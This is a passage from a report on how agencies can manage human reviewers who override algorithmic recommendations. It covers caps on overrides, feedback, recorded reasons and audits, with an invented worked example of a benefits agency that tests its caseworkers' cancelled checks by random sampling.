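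The model assumes that the caseworker knows how much good an override would do, but many reviewers misjudge this. The earlier reviewer overrode 160 of 1,000 cases, correcting 30 mistakes and spoiling 130 right answers, which reduced accuracy from 90% to 80%. Under a cap of 40 overrides, accuracy would be 87.5% if she picked at random from those 160. If she knew which were her best, and 25 of the 40 were corrections, it would be 91%. A cap therefore limits the damage from a poor reviewer, but only a reviewer who can rank her own overrides will improve on the algorithm.

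In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers' departures from a rule the researchers had reconstructed were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The study did not test a cap, and staffing and intake schedules could explain the pattern. But it illustrates the main drawback of a cap, which is that a family's chance of an exception may depend on when it asks.

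Another option is to allow overrides only in certain cases. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. This policy saves a lot of work, but people can't correct any category errors the AI makes when it is confident. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR may also rule out the policy for decisions that seriously affect someone.

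An organisation could also give more freedom to the reviewers who use it well. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each loan specialist's past decisions to estimate which version of the AI's signal would suit them best. About 45% of specialists would have received a version other than the standard one, and predicted accuracy rose by another 2.5 points. This gain is a statistical forecast, and nobody has yet tested it by giving specialists their personal versions.

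Restricting who may override the algorithm is more drastic than changing a display. Among bail judges, skill at overriding persisted over time, but most judges had too few cases to measure their skill reliably. A ranking based on such noisy results would take authority away from some good reviewers. It would also make a defendant's chance of a justified exception depend on who heard the case, although unmeasured differences in skill already have that effect.

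### Feedback, reasons and audits

Reviewers might improve if they learned how their overrides turned out, though the evidence is indirect. Players in the kitchen game gradually accepted the correct tip as they saw their results. More experienced bail judges were no better at overriding than less experienced ones, as one would expect if judges get little usable feedback in court.

Feedback could do harm if it tells judges only which released defendants missed their court dates, because the surest way for a judge to improve her record would then be to detain more people. She needs a measure that also reflects needless detentions, such as a comparison between the misconduct rate of the defendants she releases and the rate the algorithm would achieve if it released the same share. This comparison requires hundreds of cases, so it can guide her over years but not from week to week.

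Recording reasons for overrides takes little effort, but it helps only if the reasons contain information. A Kentucky judge could satisfy the rule by writing "flight risk", which repeats the conclusion. On a better form, reviewers would state which fact the algorithm lacked and how far that fact should change the prediction. The agency can then check whether cases with that fact turned out differently. If they did, the fact should be added to the next version of the algorithm, so that reviewers no longer need to correct for it.

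Audits should compare how often reviewers override the same recommendation for different groups, in each direction, and then compare the outcomes. This usually requires sensitive data such as ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus extends the legal basis for some data processing to detect bias.

### How one agency could test its overrides

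In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 20,000 claims a year. An algorithm recommends checking 2,000 of them for errors. Caseworkers cancel 400 of these checks and add 300 of their own. The 1,600 recommended checks that go ahead find 560 errors, and the 300 added checks find 60.

The agency cannot tell from these figures whether the cancellations were wise, because nobody checked the 400 claims. So it picks 100 at random, pays the claimants on time and checks the claims afterwards. It finds 30 errors, which suggests about 120 among all 400.

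The useful comparison is between the errors found with and without the overrides. The algorithm's 2,000 checks would have found about 680 errors, while the 1,900 that took place found 620, so the caseworkers saved 100 checks but missed about 60 more errors than the algorithm would have. If the algorithm ranks claims sensibly, dropping its 100 least risky checks would have saved the same effort and missed no more than about 34. Although 70% of the cancelled checks would have found nothing, that doesn't show that those cancellations were right, because most of the algorithm's checks find nothing.

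One hundred draws are not quite enough to show whether the overrides did worse than the algorithm's own ranking. The 400 cancelled checks might have found anywhere from about 90 to 150 errors, so the overrides could have missed as few as 30. Drawing 200 would narrow the range to about 100 to 140, enough to show that the overrides did worse. Even then, an agency with 20 caseworkers would have only ten draws for each, far too few to decide who deserves more freedom to override.

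The agency also needs to know what caseworkers would do without the algorithm, which it could learn by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases. If caseworkers choosing 2,000 checks without the algorithm would find 400 errors, the algorithm's gain is 280 errors, and the overrides have erased roughly a fifth of that gain.

| What the agency records | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| The score, the recommendation and the algorithm's version | Whether a change in overrides follows a change in the algorithm |
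| The final decision, and the caseworker's own view before seeing the advice in some cases | Whether the caseworker adds information or only reacts to the advice |
| The missing fact given as the reason for an override | Which private information improves decisions |
| The claimant's group, stored separately from the case file | Whether overrides favour some groups |
| How the claim reached that caseworker | Whether caseworkers had comparable cases |
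| The outcome, and why anyone checked it | Whether a result comes from the algorithm, a caseworker or the random draw |

With these records, the agency could start with the cheapest designs. It would show caseworkers which facts the algorithm used and, whenever they override it, ask what fact it lacked. Caseworkers who read claimants' letters have private information, so the loan experiment doesn't justify hiding the score on its own. The agency could instead show only the recommendation to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers and compare the results. A cap on cancellations would make sense only if better information failed to help.

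Selecting cases at random is easy here because a late check does a claimant little harm. A hospital could ask a second radiologist to reread a random tenth of the scans on which the first rejected the AI's finding, soon enough to treat anything the first had missed. An employer could interview some of the applicants its recruiters had rejected against the algorithm's advice. A court cannot jail randomly chosen people whom a judge would release, but it can assign cases to judges at random and compare their results, as the bail researchers did.
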